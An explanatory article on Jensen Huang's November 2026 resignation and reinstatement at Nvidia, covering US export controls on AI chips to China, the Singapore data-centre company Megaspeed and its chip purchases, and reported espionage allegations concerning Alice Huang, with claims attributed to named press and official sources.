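# Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia and his reinstatement, November 2026

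## Nvidia, Jensen Huang and the rules on selling AI chips to China

Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. In October, The New York Times had reported that the US government believed he had a close relationship with Alice Huang, an unrelated Chinese businesswoman. She had been an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. American intelligence sources reportedly thought that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, had recruited her as a spy. The espionage claims come mostly from officials whom the press has not named. Jensen Huang admitted marital infidelity in a memo to staff on 8 November. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the board reinstated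 him only days after Nvidia's chair had said it "does not intend" to bring him back. President Donald Trump had called for his return on 22 November. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump also said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

### The company and its founder

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video games, which requires doing much the same small calculation for many pixels at once. Training a neural network also requires an enormous number of small calculations that can run at the same time, so GPUs suit it too. AI companies now buy GPUs by the thousand to train their models and then run them for users.

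Software ties those customers to Nvidia as much as the hardware does. In the 2000s the company invested over a billion dollars in CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use GPUs for work other than graphics, and by 2024 it had five million developers. A laboratory that switches to a rival's chip has to rework code that its staff spent years writing, which may cancel out the savings from a cheaper chip. By 2025 Nvidia held more than 80% of the market for GPUs that train and run AI models. Supply was often short, and buyers appealed to Huang directly. Larry Ellison of Oracle said in 2023 that he and Elon Musk had spent a dinner with Huang "begging" for H100s, then Nvidia's most sought-after chip.

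Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026. Revenue rose 65% from the year before, and net profit was $120.1 billion. Data-centre products brought in $193.7 billion, about 90% of revenue. Growth then sped up, and revenue in the second quarter of fiscal 2027 was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

Huang had run Nvidia since April 1993, when he founded it with two other engineers, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem, who left the management to him. He kept the hierarchy very flat, with around 60 people reporting directly to him in late 2024. He owned about 3.6% of the shares, which made him one of the richest people in the world but left him far short of controlling a shareholder vote. His authority came from his record, and the directors could let him go as they could any hired manager.

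They had made little visible preparation for doing so. When Nvidia announced the resignation, it also named the director Harvey Jones as the "first-ever" chair of its board. Jones had once run Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive on top of her existing job. Nvidia, which had passed $5 trillion in market value a year earlier, had no named permanent successor, and the board was only then starting to search for one inside or outside the company.

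### Export controls from 2022 to October 2026

Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell certain goods to certain countries, or forbid the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. Under a "presumption of denial", the bureau refuses a licence application unless the exporter gives an exceptional reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application without a presumption either way.

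In October 2022 the bureau began requiring a licence to sell the most capable data-centre chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to China. Within a month Nvidia had a new chip for China, the A800, which fell just within the limits. In October 2023 the bureau tightened the limits, and the A800 then needed a licence too, so Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet the new limits.

The 2023 rules also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. From 17 November 2023 an exporter needed a licence to supply a company, wherever the chips were going, if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Otherwise a Chinese internet company could have had the chips delivered to an office in Malaysia.

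In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and moved the 2023 requirement into the same part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule's demands, which could have left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the 2023 requirement still stood. The bureau issued the guidance on a Sunday, which suggests that people had been asking about the requirement. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) described the gap as a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had itself created, through which the best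 American chips might have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries for almost a year. Tom's Hardware relayed a claim that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone that way, but this is not an official count.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The administration reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government got 15% of the proceeds. Late that month, Kress told analysts that the government had published no regulation to put the 15% into law, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part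 of its annual report, lists about $60 million in H20 revenue under the new licences. That is roughly 0.03% of the company's total revenue of $215.9 billion.

The Chinese government was part of the reason. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The regulator wanted them to buy Chinese chips instead. Huang said he was "disappointed".

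On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25% cut for the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out on 15 January. It moved chips below two technical limits from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The limits were a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" of 21,000, a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The H200 was under both limits, but Nvidia's leading Blackwell processors, the next generation, and the Rubin chips that followed them were not.

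The conditions were demanding, starting with a requirement that exporters certify that Chinese orders would not delay American customers' orders for the same chip or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what US customers had received. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment in the United States before export.

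The government also uses that last condition to collect its 25%. Nvidia's supply chain is mostly in Asia, but chips bound for China must first go to the United States for testing, and they incur a 25% tariff on arrival. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and this charge is, at least in form, a tax on imports.

By mid-January David Sacks, a Trump adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Nvidia received a licence for small quantities in February, but told investors it did not know whether Beijing would let any in. By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received a chip. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told Congress on 14 July that shipments had begun but were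 "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

It is unclear whether American or Chinese caution did more to hold up the shipments. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, pointed to scrutiny in both capitals. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. If they are right, Beijing delayed the sales more than Washington did. In August, China began to admit H200s under case-by-case import licences, starting with ByteDance and Tencent. Even then, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to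 be up to 100,000 chips apiece, outside the mainland. That requirement fits poorly with the January rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

### Diversion and remote access

Two ways around the controls come up again and again in the Huang affair, and the law treated them very differently.

Diversion means moving controlled chips to a buyer or country that the export rules bar. The original sale may be lawful, as when a customer in a permitted country buys a server and someone later sends it to China or hands it to a Chinese company's local unit. Without a licence, that later transfer is illegal, because the rules cover re-exports from a third country and transfers within one as well as the first shipment out of the United States.

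In a well-known example, Reuters reported in April 2024 that Chinese buyers had allegedly used tenders to acquire banned Nvidia chips in servers from the American manufacturers Supermicro and Dell. Such an allegation doesn't establish whether the manufacturer, a reseller or the buyer broke the law. By the time a chip is found somewhere it shouldn't be, it is one component inside another company's machine, which may have changed hands several times.

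Remote access means renting the use of chips in a data centre abroad. The customer sends data and code over the internet and receives the results, so no hardware crosses a border where customs could stop it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy a cutting-edge Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. The January rule covered renting only for H200-class chips going to China under the new licences. Applicants had to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and the buyer had to keep unauthorised users out.

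On the eve of the scandal, in October 2026, the position was roughly this:

| Transaction | US rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 or weaker chip, exported from the US to a buyer in China | Licence needed, case-by-case review, 25% tariff on the way through the US |
| Leading Blackwell or Rubin chip to a buyer in China | Licence needed, denial presumed |
| Advanced AI chip to a Chinese company's unit in another country | Licence needed, denial presumed |
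| Advanced AI chip to a non-Chinese data-centre company in Singapore or Malaysia | No licence requirement enforced |
| Chinese company renting those chips from the data-centre company | Generally lawful |
| Data-centre company passing the chips themselves to a Chinese company | Diversion, illegal without a licence |

The bottom three rows matter most for a company like Megaspeed, which bought Nvidia's chips in large numbers and ran data centres outside China. Giving the same Chinese user access to the same chips could be an ordinary cloud contract or a crime, depending on who really owned and controlled the chips. On 16 November, four days after Huang resigned, the Commerce Department moved to close the rental route with a rule. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 90 days later.

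The May guidance had left another gap by allowing genuine data-centre operators to go on using the chips they already had until further notice. In July Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, asked Kessler why Chinese companies should keep Blackwell chips they might have got through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report themselves, an answer Huizenga called unacceptable.

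### Huang's case for selling, and the case against

Huang lobbied for looser rules in public and in person. At the Computex trade fair in Taipei in May 2025, he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. He met Trump at the White House that July, days before Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume. When the 15% deal became public in August, Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated it down.

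Trump and Huang got on well, which GamesBeat attributes to Huang's emphasis on bringing high-value technology jobs to the United States. In 2026 Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and in November he welcomed Huang's return to Nvidia, calling him a "Great Patriot and National Treasure". When the allegations broke, Huang, who was at the centre of them, had been bargaining with the president over the same trade they concerned, though none of this proves that his lobbying produced the H200 decision.

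Huang argues that Chinese developers will build AI whatever Washington does, and that the United States is better off if they build it on American chips. If they are cut off, he argues, they will buy from Chinese chipmakers, whose products will improve with the revenue and feedback, and programmers will write for those chips instead of for CUDA. Nvidia raises a similar concern in its annual report about freely available AI models, some of which it publishes itself. If developers run such models on competitors' hardware, demand for Nvidia's could fall. In August 2025 the company warned investors that it might be "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market if it could not make a competitive chip that Washington would approve, as Fortune (2025) reported. Kessler adopted much of this reasoning on the government's behalf, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that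 selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Critics argue that China cannot yet make enough good AI chips, so each one that Nvidia sells there adds computing power that Chinese laboratories, and possibly the Chinese military, would otherwise lack. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also objected that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" in wider talks with Beijing. He pointed out in July that the Commerce Department had put no Chinese company on its main export blacklist since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the department was holding off on listing the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions. Chris McGuire, a critic of the department's enforcement,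 blamed the subsidiary loophole on its decision not to enforce certain controls.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast Chinese chipmakers can catch up, and whether American sales slow them. Beijing's conduct is the best evidence available, and it partly supports each side. Beijing has turned away Nvidia's chips to protect its own industry, so Washington can't keep China dependent on them just by offering more, which weakens Huang's argument. But the same conduct suggests that the controls had already pushed China towards substitutes, as he said they would. Investors seemed to think so too, and shares in the Chinese AI chipmaker Cambricon rose 15.7% on one day in August 2025. Yet Beijing started admitting H200s a year later, a few at a time, which it would have had little reason to do if it were confident in its domestic supply.

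In February 2026 Nvidia forecast sales of $78 billion for the following quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre processors in China. That weakens a common argument for selling there, that the company needs Chinese revenue to stay ahead.

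## Megaspeed and Alice Huang before October 2026

Megaspeed began as the foreign arm of 7Road, a Chinese game company listed in Hong Kong that also had a cloud-computing business. In March 2023, five months after Washington first restricted the A100 and H100, 7Road transferred its Singapore subsidiary to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le. The subsidiary, founded in 2015, was renamed Megaspeed International, and she became its managing director. Much of what is known about the business comes from *康伟与黄乐的算力帝国崩塌 鸠占鹊巢后前景几何* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that draws on hundreds of internal documents and interviews with unnamed insiders.

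She held the title for eight months. In November 2023 Swiftdata, a Singapore company a few weeks old with a registered capital of 50,000 Singapore dollars, bought Megaspeed. Swiftdata's sole shareholder was Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean also known as James Tan, who also became a director of Megaspeed. Thairath Online reports that four days after the sale Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, which let it offer computing on Nvidia's whole range of GPUs. Caixin dates the partnership to 14 November, which puts the sale at about 10 November.

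A week later, on 17 November, the US rule on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries took effect. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, so if Megaspeed had still been part of 7Road, it would have needed a licence for every advanced chip. If Alice Huang had owned it, it might have faced awkward questions about where its headquarters really were. The sale to a Singaporean came just in time to avoid both problems. The timing is consistent with an attempt to get around the rule, but doesn't prove there was one.

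Reporters later tried to find Tan, with little success. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, traced the address of another of his companies to a co-working space, where the receptionist had no record of the company. Caixin's informants say that Tan signed papers, but that the person in charge was Kang Wei, a Shanghai financier who is not listed as a director or legal representative in any of the companies' documents. They also say that most of the staff worked in China under contract to companies Kang controlled. Some of these informants may have taken sides in a later fight for control of Megaspeed, so their account needs some caution. But it agrees with what a human resources manager in Singapore had told The New York Times a year earlier, that most of the directors lived in China and seldom visited.

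### Where the money came from

Megaspeed's assets grew from $75 in 2022 to $32.9 million in 2023 and $2.98 billion in 2024, according to Hong Kong press reports of its Singapore filings cited in *Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Its revenue rose from zero to $294 million in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), and it lost $20 million after tax. The company had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and six months later it was importing servers worth tens of millions of dollars at a time.

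Most of the money seems to have come from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Caixin found that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed more than $2 billion in advance in early 2024 for the use of about 5,000 servers. An advance payment adds to a company's assets when it arrives, but the company records it as revenue only as it delivers the service. That would explain how a firm with $294 million in sales could have ten times as much in assets.

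The business plan that Caixin obtained suggests that the arrangement was deliberate. Megaspeed wanted to become Asia's equivalent of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips on a very large scale. Under the plan, a Chinese cloud company would first agree with Nvidia on the specification, price and quantity of GPUs. It would then sign a lease with Megaspeed that guaranteed a minimum payment, and Megaspeed would buy those chips from Nvidia, install them abroad and run them. Insiders told Caixin that the purpose from the start was to meet Chinese demand that the export controls had pushed overseas.

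Some of the plan reads like a sales pitch. Megaspeed said it had secured half of Nvidia's allocation for the Asia-Pacific region in the last quarter of 2023, or nearly 3,000 servers. Those would have cost more than $700 million at the prices it later paid, which it clearly didn't have. An allocation may have meant only a place in the queue. The plan's 2024 revenue forecast of $320 million was much more accurate.

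Apex kept ordering, and by mid-2025 it had signed up for eight batches of computing power. The last two, due around the turn of the year, made up about 70% of the total capacity. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters later reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 with a combined value of $13.3 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). That total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping entries, and Reuters could not establish which of the deals went through.

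### The investigation of October 2025

Few people outside the industry had heard of Megaspeed before The New York Times published *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* in 2025. Its reporters visited sites in four countries, interviewed more than 30 people and reviewed shipping records. They found that Speedmatrix, a subsidiary that Megaspeed set up in Malaysia in early 2024, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025. The shipments were worth nearly $2 billion, about half of it in the first three months.

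An early shipment of servers worth $25.4 million left Los Angeles by air for Kuala Lumpur in June 2024. The servers held H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed for China before the 2023 rules barred it. The importer's registered address was a run-down shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign over the door. Speedmatrix also had an office with reflective glass and fingerprint scanners in a shopping mall in Johor, the Malaysian state across the border from Singapore. An administrator leaving for lunch said it was "not clear" what the company did.

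Most of the equipment came from Aivres Systems, a server maker in San Jose, California. WireScreen, a corporate-records service, identifies Aivres as the American subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese server company. The United States put Inspur on its export blacklist in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) sets out Megaspeed's own records, which show four orders from Aivres for H100 and H200 servers. The orders total about 6,500 machines and $1.6 billion, which is roughly consistent with the trade data.

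The servers went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Megaspeed mostly rented the space. A May 2025 agreement covered 96 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia over seven years for $897 million. Another project would have put 625 systems in Indonesia, and the company planned to install 85 racks of Blackwell servers in Bangkok.

In September 2024 an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security visited one of these sites, at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that Nvidia equipment there was still in boxes. This worried officials because smugglers sometimes keep chips on hand for an inspection and then ship them elsewhere. They suspected that some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

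Boxes are weak evidence by themselves. Speedmatrix had received about $1 billion of hardware in three months, and a new operator could easily have had servers waiting for power, cooling or floor space. A second visit with a list of serial numbers would settle the question by showing whether the same machines were now installed.

Malaysian trade records indicate that the shipments had stopped by late July 2025. Morgan Stanley had expected Megaspeed to buy up to $3.2 billion of Nvidia's best computers over the following year.

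### Following one order through the law

Megaspeed's records list an order by Speedmatrix for 2,248 servers with H200 chips, at $547 million, and an agreement with Apex for 2,248 "computing modules", at $445 million. The matching number suggests that these were the same machines, bought for one customer. Suppose they were, and that every delivery took place. Under the rules as they stood until November 2026, the route would have looked like this:

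1. Nvidia sells the chips to Aivres in California. This is legal. Inspur is on the blacklist, but Aivres trades as an American company, and legal experts told The New York Times that it could buy freely.
2. Aivres ships the finished servers to Speedmatrix in Malaysia. This needs no licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is Singaporean. If the parent has its headquarters in China, the shipment is illegal, even if the servers never leave Malaysia.
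3. Speedmatrix installs the servers in a rented hall. This is legal.
4. Apex pays for computing time, and Alibaba's engineers in China log in over the internet. This is generally legal, unless Speedmatrix acquired the chips on Alibaba's behalf.
5. Someone sends the servers on to China, or hands the machines themselves over to Apex. This is diversion, and without a licence it is illegal.

Singapore's law could also apply, because the country punishes fraud even though it does not enforce other countries' export controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. If a company declared in Singapore that the servers would stay in Malaysia, knowing they would not, the false declaration would be the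 offence, wherever the chips ended up.

Most of the public argument has been about smuggling to China, for which there is the least evidence. The records Reuters saw do not show any hardware reaching China or identify the end users. The shipment to Malaysia and the rental to Apex are better documented, and both raise legal questions.

Whether the shipment needed a licence depends on where Megaspeed had its headquarters. Officially, it was in Singapore, where a New York Times reporter found two employees in the office. If Caixin's informants are right, Megaspeed made its decisions and did most of its work in China, despite having a Singaporean shareholder on its register. The Commerce Department could then argue that Speedmatrix had needed a licence all along.

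Whether the rental was legal depends on what counts as buying chips for someone else. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 more with Blackwell chips, about $3.45 million a system in both cases. Four months later Speedmatrix recorded an order for 249 Blackwell systems from Aivres at about $3.2 million each, before extra components. So Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary, seems to have deposited roughly the full price of the hardware before Megaspeed bought it. A prosecutor would call that a purchase by Alibaba through a middleman. Alibaba could reply that a small supplier can't finance billions of dollars of equipment without its customer's help, that Megaspeed kept the machines, and that the contract was for a service running to March 2028. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.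 Washington blacklisted both Apex and Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, citing the risk of diversion.

### Nvidia's defence, and what its inspections could show

Nvidia defended Megaspeed in October 2025. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the compliance team had looked into Megaspeed and found that a company headquartered outside China owned and operated it, with "no China shareholders". Nvidia's staff had visited the sites several times, most recently that week, and had found no evidence of diversion. Rizzo said Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud", as US rules allowed. Nvidia officials said Megaspeed had raised no red flags. Megaspeed said it complied fully with the law.

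The share register supported the claim about ownership, but it would also have done so if the listed owner were a nominee. At Swiftdata's address, The New York Times found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach Tan. Nvidia could have found this out with one visit. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, saw "many red flags", including the ownership claims and the possible ties to blacklisted companies.

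"Small" is also questionable. Two billion dollars was under 2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales of about $115 billion that year, but the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes Megaspeed as Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia.

The site visits deserve more weight because Nvidia's staff did inspect the data centres. But an inspector can only count the machines in a hall on a given day, and ruling out diversion requires comparing counts from every site and warehouse with everything the customer imported. Bloomberg attempted this comparison in December 2025 and, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centres. The missing chips may have gone to China, or they may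 have been in storage or at sites Nvidia had not visited. "No evidence of diversion" was probably an honest report of what the inspectors found, but on Bloomberg's figures they had not seen a large part of the stock.

Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* describes a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding and advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai, for work on restricted Nvidia GPUs. The staff could have been running servers in Malaysia remotely, which the rules largely permitted, so the advertisements don't show that any chips were in Shanghai. Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that it had no clear evidence of violations.

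A visit to a data centre also could not show who was using the chips over the internet. Nvidia had little legal reason to ask, because renting to Chinese customers was mostly allowed. But if Chinese cloud companies settled their orders with Nvidia before Megaspeed placed them, as the business plan describes, Nvidia knew whose demand it was filling. The plan sets out how deals were supposed to work, but only Nvidia's own correspondence could show that they worked that way.

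US officials also passed on their concerns about Megaspeed to Nvidia, Singapore and Malaysia after the visit of September 2024, according to the people who described the boxed equipment. About half of Speedmatrix's purchases came after that visit, but it isn't clear how soon after it Nvidia was warned. Singapore's home affairs ministry says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when US officials checked the company's shipments there, so at least some of these conversations may have taken place months after the visit.

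In October 2025 Nvidia said that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not explain why. By November 2026 it was instead saying that it had cut Megaspeed off in 2025, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026).

### Alice Huang's career and her role in the company

Alice Huang was born in the early 1980s in Xiangtan, Hunan province, where her parents worked for a state-owned company. Caixin reports that she went to a local medical training school, later took a master's degree in media management at Hong Kong Baptist University, worked briefly for Hunan's television station and interned at the state broadcaster CCTV. She then had junior jobs at HSBC's private bank and at Citic Securities. An official biography from a former employer described her as having been a television reporter for state media and a private banker, but The New York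 Times could not confirm either job. If Caixin is right, the biography mostly exaggerated real experience.

Around 2015 she joined Hexi Investment, a private fund manager in Shanghai, where she became an executive director and managed funds. Kang Wei, who founded Hexi in 2010, had been a well-known stock-market strategist before he ran a mutual-fund company. He placed second in a national ranking in 2004, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou's *Alice Huang's Rise* (2026). Hexi moved from trading shares into takeovers, games companies and then data centres. She came to the Singapore subsidiary through Hexi's investment in 7Road. People who knew her and Kang thought they were a couple, and a former employee called Megaspeed a husband-and-wife business.

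Her background was in finance, and her work at Megaspeed seems to have had little to do with engineering. Caixin's sources say Kang ran the operation while she handled personnel, administration and the relationship with Jensen Huang. Just after midnight in early June 2024, at a bar in Taipei, she told a group of technology executives that she could get Huang to join them. Parker Schmitt, the head of the software company NetThunder, recalled that Huang "immediately showed up". He drank a shot of whiskey with the group, and NetThunder posted photographs of him with her. In May 2025 she and Huang left a Taipei restaurant together after a business dinner with other suppliers, and a television crew filmed her waiting behind him while he handed out noodles to onlookers.

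A person close to Nvidia said that Huang had already planned to attend the party, and two other Nvidia executives came with him. Rizzo said that Nvidia's field teams often host groups of customers at conferences and may ask Huang to visit when he is available. The first big shipments reached Malaysia a few weeks later, but Megaspeed had been an Nvidia Cloud Partner since the previous November and Apex had paid its advance by then. The Taipei evenings show that a little-known customer had unusually easy access to Nvidia's chief executive, but not that he got her any chips. The reports that she spied for China, which Beijing denies, came later.

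Alice Huang's formal position at Megaspeed is unclear. According to the filings, she left as managing director in November 2023, but she continued to call herself chief executive. Singapore's police investigated her in 2025 as the company's "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers", and she was present when the American officials visited on 24 June. Police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, but found too little evidence to charge her over the server declarations.

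Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025, according to Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). The company thus in effect concedes that she still had a role almost two years after the filings stopped listing her. The human resources manager in Singapore gave The New York Times a slightly different account that autumn, saying she had stepped down months earlier to attend to other businesses.

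Kang had apparently run the company without a title, so giving one up may not have meant losing control. Caixin reports that Kang and Alice Huang have both since lost control of Megaspeed. Kang is in custody over a separate matter, and Alice Huang has returned to Hexi's Shanghai office, where she works as a go-between on investment deals.

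## What was alleged about spying and chip supply

The anonymous officials behind most of the spying claims used several terms for Alice Huang that mean different things. An intelligence officer works for a spy service. An intelligence asset gives the service information for money, out of loyalty or under pressure, and may not be its employee. A contact is someone the service talks to. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that officials considered her an asset. A month later the FBI was reportedly saying that the intelligence did not show this, although officials agreed that she had been in touch with people linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

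### The first report, 29 October

On 29 October the Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was an asset who was sending information to Beijing, and that they had learned of her close relationship with Jensen Huang by keeping her under surveillance. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026), the newspaper relied on people briefed on the surveillance, who said it was continuing. Such briefings usually summarise the material, so these people may never have seen the intercepted messages.

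Officials had also briefed Trump, who chose not to act. The Times reported that he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales, which were helping to drive the economy and the stock market, and of complicating trade with China. TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) dates the briefing to 2025. Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025, so he heard about her either before the announcement or within about three weeks after it. Either way, he knew before the Commerce Department wrote the sales into its rules the following January.

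That looks bad, but there are other possible reasons for holding back. Counterintelligence investigators often leave a suspect alone so they can keep listening, and some of Trump's advisers may have told him the evidence was thin. The White House, the CIA and the National Security Agency declined to comment.

Nvidia denied the report (ABC News, *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted*, 2026), and Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that his ties with Megaspeed were routine (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report*, 2026). Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that customers like Megaspeed received "ordinary business information" and nothing relevant to national security. Megaspeed said its "current leadership" was committed to getting to the facts, wording that somewhat distanced the company from Alice Huang. She did not respond to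 the newspaper.

Other outlets soon reported that US officials had not yet concluded that she was a spy (Deutscher, 2026, *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang*). On 12 November the Justice Department said that it had not yet reached that conclusion either. The claim that "officials had concluded" she was a spy was therefore true of some officials, but it wasn't the government's settled view.

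### The ministry and the memo, 6 November

*China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026) describes a follow-up report by the Times on 6 November. Officials told the newspaper that the Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang, and that she and Jensen Huang were romantically involved.

The most important new evidence was a classified memo from Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, that had circulated among Trump's senior policymakers that spring. According to TechSpot, the memo said the ministry had recruited her to learn about American AI chips and possibly to influence Huang to push for China to get Nvidia's most advanced processors. *Exclusive-US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang’s return* (Banco, 2026) describes the memo's finding a little more cautiously,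 as a recruitment "potentially as an asset". A memo from one cabinet member carries weight, but it is not a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies. Headlines also tended to omit its two hedges, "possibly" and "potentially".

The Times also reported that she came from a circle of companies and investors that had used connections with Shanghai officials to enter the data centre business. The group had invested in a cybersecurity subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a large maker of military technology. She therefore moved among people with ties to the Chinese state, but so do a great many Chinese financiers, and such ties are weak evidence of espionage.

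Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who runs the Jamestown Foundation, told the Times that the ministry would want such a source because it is interested in the technical specifications of new products and in shaping decisions about them. He said Huang "wields a lot of power". Rizzo replied that Nvidia's customers do not ask it to press Washington on China policy. He added that Beijing had strictly limited imports of Nvidia's data-centre products and promoted domestic alternatives such as Huawei's.

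It would be very hard to tell whether she influenced Huang's lobbying for looser rules, because he had obvious commercial reasons to want the Chinese market open and argued for it in public throughout.

### Chip supply and DeepSeek

On 10 November, The Information reported in *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* that Jensen Huang and Alice Huang had known each other since at least 2023 and that their rapport had "facilitated" shipments of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* puts the number of banned chips moved into China at 240,000, mostly H100s and H200s.

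These two numbers work out to about $31,000 a chip, which is plausible. Megaspeed's records show H200 servers at about $243,000 each, or roughly $30,000 a chip at the usual eight to a server. The prices may match only because someone calculated one of the two numbers from the other. The total is far larger than Megaspeed's recorded H100 and H200 orders from the server maker Aivres, which come to about 6,500 machines, or 52,000 chips. The rest would have had to go through other companies in the network or through deals outside those records. According to EconoTimes, the Times had put purchases by a single Megaspeed affiliate at $4.8 billion or more, so the network does seem to have bought far more than those four orders covered.

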